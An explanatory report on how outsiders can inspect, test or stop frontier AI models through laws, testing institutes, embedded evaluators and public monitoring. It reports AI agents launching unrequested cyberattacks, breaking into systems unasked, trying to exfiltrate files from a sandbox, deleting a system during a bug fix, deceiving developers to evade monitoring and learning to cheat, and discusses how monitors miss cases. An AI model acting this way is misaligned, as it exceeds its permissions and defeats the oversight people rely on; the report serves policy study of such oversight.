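Some insiders suggested keeping the strongest models within the companies and selling only products built with them, for example in science and mathematics. This would make it harder for customers to misuse a model, and nobody could copy it without stealing it. But the risks of internal deployment would remain. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson said, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training.

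## 2023 to December 2026: what outsiders can inspect or stop

If a company keeps its strongest models internal, as some insiders suggested in November 2026, laws that apply only to released models may never cover them. Outsiders can oversee a model by getting information about it, by testing it, or by stopping its developer from training, using or releasing it. Most existing arrangements give outsiders some information, but few let them run their own tests, and hardly any let them stop a developer.

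| Form of oversight | See | Test | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | Government, from training onwards | No | No |
| EU AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Commission, sometimes before training ends | Commission, mainly once the model is on the market | Commission, within the EU market |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Public at release; a state office for internal use | No | No |
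| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Public and a state office, mainly at release | No | No |
| Government testing institutes | What the developer shares | With the developer's consent, usually before release | No |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Outside auditors, on terms agreed with each company | As agreed | No |
| Embedded evaluators, since October 2026 | Agreed parts of training and internal deployment | As agreed | No |
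| California's lawsuit against OpenAI, November 2026 | Attorney general, through subpoenas | No | A court could, at any stage |

### The European law

The European Union's AI Act is the only law in the table that lets a public body see, test and stop a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models. A common estimate of the operations needed is

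C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European threshold but well below the 10^26 that Biden's order used and that California uses now.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold for systemic risk or learning that they will reach it, so the notice may be due before training ends.

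On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are weaker before a model is released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so the Act may not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Commission also cannot halt a training run in California, although a developer that wants to sell the finished model in Europe has a reason to listen to the Commission before then.

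### The American laws

Biden's order applied from an earlier stage. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government about their training plans, their security for model weights and the results of their own safety tests. The government could not refuse permission to continue. After President Trump revoked the order, states wrote their own rules.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law is unusual in covering internal deployment, but the office receives the company's own summary and has no right to examine the model.

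Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such deception and the model's behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

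New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an office to oversee them. Neither state can test a model or forbid its release under these laws. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that laws in California, New York, Illinois, Colorado and Texas will continue to set the minimum that companies must meet, because most Democratic proposals in Congress would let states keep stricter rules.

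### California's lawsuit

California relied on much older kinds of law when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state wants a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely and to pay for its violations.

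Such an order could cover training and testing, which SB 53 leaves to the company. But the court would have to decide what "safely" means without an established technical standard, and a lawsuit usually begins after something has gone wrong.

The case also shows that information can be hard to get even with legal powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports his complaint that the company had supplied little beyond public information, its own blog posts and redacted descriptions of incidents. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with his office and published its own technical report and an independent one. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

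California has a financial reason to treat the AI industry gently. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that companies there attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That makes it less likely that the state sued without serious consideration, though the allegations could still be false.

### Testing by consent

Government institutes are much more skilled than in 2023, when the UK government worried that states could hardly check models at all. Britain's AISI has since built the Zero Energy network and tested models before release. It saw GPT-6 Astra launch unrequested attacks in simulation but had no power to block the model's release. OpenAI released the model with its cyber filters on, although they had been off in the simulation.

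This arrangement depends on the developer's consent, so an institute has a reason to avoid antagonising the companies it tests. But the institute gets access that few laws provide, and it can test a model quickly, while a regulator with formal powers might first have to defend its request in court.

Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord of 29 September, which also relies on consent. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it left open the possibility of regulation. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

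Developers outside the accord have made no such promise. The Vanguard USA article mentions a claim by the AI company Cohere that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

### Did the companies admit embedded evaluators?

Amodei and Altman's September pledge of embedded evaluators addresses a weakness in testing before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where a model runs. An outsider who receives only the finished model can't check these procedures.

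Anthropic began fulfilling its pledge within weeks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. METR's November report on the speed of AI research at Anthropic was evidence that such access can produce findings the public would not otherwise get.

Anthropic's choice of first evaluator is harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, that it pays Accenture for the work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would fund their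 own work.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company set out rules for access, publication and settling disputes. Each evaluator has a defined task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for signs that models try to undermine attempts to align or control them or their successors, in training, testing and internal deployment.
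- METR is examining alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.
- Transluce, a research organisation, has a six-week pilot reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
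- Goodfire analyses models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

Altman had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

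That rule matters because an evaluator would obviously have wanted to meet the two employees who had warned about poor monitoring before July. A worried employee may stay silent if the company has to know about the conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen access over time.

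In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. This seems right. Apollo's investigation is serious, since six people will work on it for four months (about two person-years), but an ordinary employee does not need permission to talk to colleagues.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

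Evaluators cannot stop anything themselves, so their influence depends on what they may publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. But in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

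Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports but would redact confidential information. It said evaluators could disclose if it had made major redactions.

The companies have good reason to keep their training methods secret, because an evaluator who learns them could help a rival, deliberately or not. But one source told Reuters that the same information can be essential for judging a model's risk. For example, the details of a reinforcement learning run might help a competitor copy it and also explain why a model learned to cheat.

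Apollo Research therefore insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can then distinguish an evaluator that looked and found nothing from one that wasn't allowed to look. This is a valuable minimum, though readers still don't learn what the missing evidence would have shown.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators test specific safety claims by the developer. For example, a single uncovered agent would disprove the claim "Our monitors cover every internal agent". The approach works less well for dangers the developer has made no claim about. Apollo also warned that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Since companies choose their evaluators and can decline to renew a pilot, evaluators have some reason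 to soften their criticism.

### Watching from outside

Outsiders can see some signs of trouble without a company's permission. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) examines whether investigators could detect AI systems outside human control from public traces, much as they track weapons programmes from satellite images and shipping records. It draws on interviews with 14 experts and considers two situations. In the first, an agent escapes and acquires resources. In the second, an organisation legitimately deploys an agent that then goes beyond its task.

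In December 2025, an Amazon coding agent given a routine bug to fix deleted and rebuilt the system it was working on, causing a 13-hour outage.

The most promising public traces are conversation logs that users share online, because they can show a model deceiving someone or ignoring instructions. Investigators can also search internet records for unexpected connections or copies, and compare an agent's reports to its operators with its actions.

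Bollinger and colleagues thought the most reliable place to look was the traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, since an agent must contact one of them for each step of its reasoning. But the public can't see most of this traffic, though the cloud companies can. The researchers rated unexpected copying as hard to detect without a regulator's access, and concluded that no one can use public sources to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

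The method is therefore better suited to finding patterns over months than to stopping an attack within hours. Nobody had yet tested it against a confirmed loss of control. It works worst for an agent that runs entirely on its owner's computer, which need not contact a cloud company.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Outsiders can test it more thoroughly than any closed model because they have the weights, but nobody can recall the copies. If the European Commission ordered a developer to withdraw the model, people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

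The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), sets out points of agreement from a May meeting of more than 100 people from 13 countries. It estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. On that estimate, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between December 2026 and September 2027.

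An open-weight model would not come with the precautions that companies added after July. OpenAI can monitor every action of an agent on its own servers and switch it off. Someone who runs an agent at home may have no sandbox or monitor, and may not notice if it goes beyond its task. So even a developer that behaves perfectly can't ensure that its open-weight model stays under control.

The Singapore Consensus mentions that some agents already earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. It reports a credible fear among scientists that some systems could soon behave like an invasive species on the internet, but says current systems are not yet capable of causing a full loss of control.

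There is still a good case for publishing weights. Researchers can study the inside of a model and repeat one another's experiments without asking a company. A hospital can keep patients' data on its own machines, and a small firm can adapt a model to a language or task that large companies ignore. One of the UK government's concerns in 2023 was dependence on the few companies at the frontier, which open models reduce.

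In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA declined to recommend restrictions because there was not enough evidence to determine whether the risks outweighed these benefits. It wanted the government to gather evidence, judge it against set indicators and act if the risks grew. That was reasonable at the time, but the evidence on cyberattacks is now considerably stronger.

Because publication is irreversible, there is a case for testing first. Suppose that a delay costs the public a benefit of b per month, that tests would take m months, and that they would prevent a harm of H with probability p. The delay is worthwhile if

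p × H > m × b.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a six-month delay has a 2% chance of preventing $50 billion of damage and costs $100 million a month. The expected benefit is $1 billion and the cost is $0.6 billion, so waiting is better. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, the chance of preventing the damage may fall close to zero, because an attacker can use that model instead. A delay by one developer therefore achieves less than a rule that covers all developers, including those in other countries.

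Bengio and colleagues recommend testing what an open model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm. They also recommend removing dangerous material from the training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to remove later. Since neither measure is certain to work, they want software flaws fixed faster and orders for synthetic DNA screened as well, which would help no matter which model an attacker uses.

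### What to regulate

Supporters of binding rules on large developers argue that the summer's incidents began in training and testing, before any customer was involved. Only a few companies can build frontier models, so a regulator would have few to supervise. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful, because people have more trouble understanding why they act as they do. Her institute wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer.

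Opponents can reply that rules written for today's models may soon be useless, and that large companies can afford paperwork that would ruin a small competitor. High thresholds for computing power or revenue largely protect small firms, but they don't keep the rules from becoming obsolete. Some lawmakers, for instance, want companies to keep a "kill switch", but the automatic stop on OpenAI's September training run failed when the company needed it. A useful law would have to require companies to test the switch as well as have one.

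Another view is that the law should regulate the use of AI but not its development. A model that can help either a chemist or a poisoner is not harmful in itself, and existing laws already punish poisoning. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 fits this view fairly well. According to AP's summary, the White House asked Congress to protect children, restrain electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI.

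In an essay quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Altman and Pachocki compared AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, which made cars safe enough for widespread use without stopping people from driving. The comparison supports rules on use, but car makers must also meet safety standards and recall faulty cars.

Rules on use work well against a criminal who asks a model for help, but it is not obvious how they would apply to the Hugging Face attack, where nobody asked the agents to break in. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, has drafted a bill to cover such cases. According to the National Law Review, it would make a developer liable if its AI system caused harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. This would give companies a stronger reason to prevent ordinary break-ins, but no company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

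Private evaluators have expertise that governments often lack. METR can examine a training run today, while a new agency might need years to recruit staff. Companies already hire private auditors to check their accounts, but those audits are credible because laws require them and punish auditors who mislead investors. The embedded evaluators have no such legal backing. Purser's proposal would combine private expertise with legal force by making private audits compulsory, which seems more promising than relying on companies' goodwill or on a regulator that does not yet exist.

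Trump opposes anything that might slow the industry, which he regards as essential to competition with other countries and to the stock market. The competition argument has merit, since a slowdown in the United States alone could let China catch up. But his administration's chip policy fits that argument poorly. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, one of its advanced chips, to China. In November the Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips abroad.

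If such limits keep Chinese developers further behind, the United States can slow down with less risk of losing its lead. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that the limits would also strengthen the US position in negotiating a treaty. He wants a slowdown while models are near the human level, so that companies have time to test them and check their work.

A group called Irreplaceable began a campaign in December to halt all frontier development, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. A ban is easy to explain, as Wiblin says, but it has to apply before anyone trains such a system. It would therefore need a measurable limit on training, which would raise all the difficulties of the perplexity proposal.

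### What Congress could pass

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Several of their plans would give outsiders more access. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate's commerce committee, has called for enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author has not accepted the changes.

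Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for making frontier developers adopt risk-management frameworks. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats have 56, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats hold at least 259 House seats, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

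Congress can still investigate without the president's agreement. Committee chairs can demand documents and question executives under oath, so they could ask which models a company is training and which test results it has not published. House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Companies can decline until Congress makes such reports compulsory, though declining is more awkward once the committee asking can issue subpoenas.

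### What overseeing automated AI research would take

None of these arrangements was designed for a laboratory where AI does much of the research. The Singapore Consensus treats this as a separate problem, because developers now use AI to carry out and supervise parts of their safety work. Its contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

They wanted outsiders to have measures of how much AI research is automated, and secure systems for notifying public authorities when a company's internal use of AI crosses a legal threshold. Anthropic's figure for the work that Claude leads is one such measure, but no authority receives comparable figures from every developer.

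Outsiders would also need to check the AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Anthropic's automated filters, for example, send only a few cases to a person, and an evaluator who reads only those cases learns little about what the filters missed. The evaluator would learn more by drawing random records from those the filters cleared, or by planting misconduct to see whether the filters catch it. Bengio and colleagues also want models' written reasoning to stay honest and readable, and they want tests that still work when a model suspects it is being tested.

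They propose a "double-blind" system to protect secrets. Evaluators could test the model without being able to copy it, and the company would not know exactly which tests they ran, so it could not train the model to pass them. Special features in computer chips might also let a company or country prove that it had kept an agreement without revealing how its models work. That would make an agreement between the United States and China easier to verify.

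Engineers still have to build much of what outsiders would need to scrutinize AI systems securely. The Singapore Consensus says that this is known to be possible, but that companies have not done much of what they could. It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.
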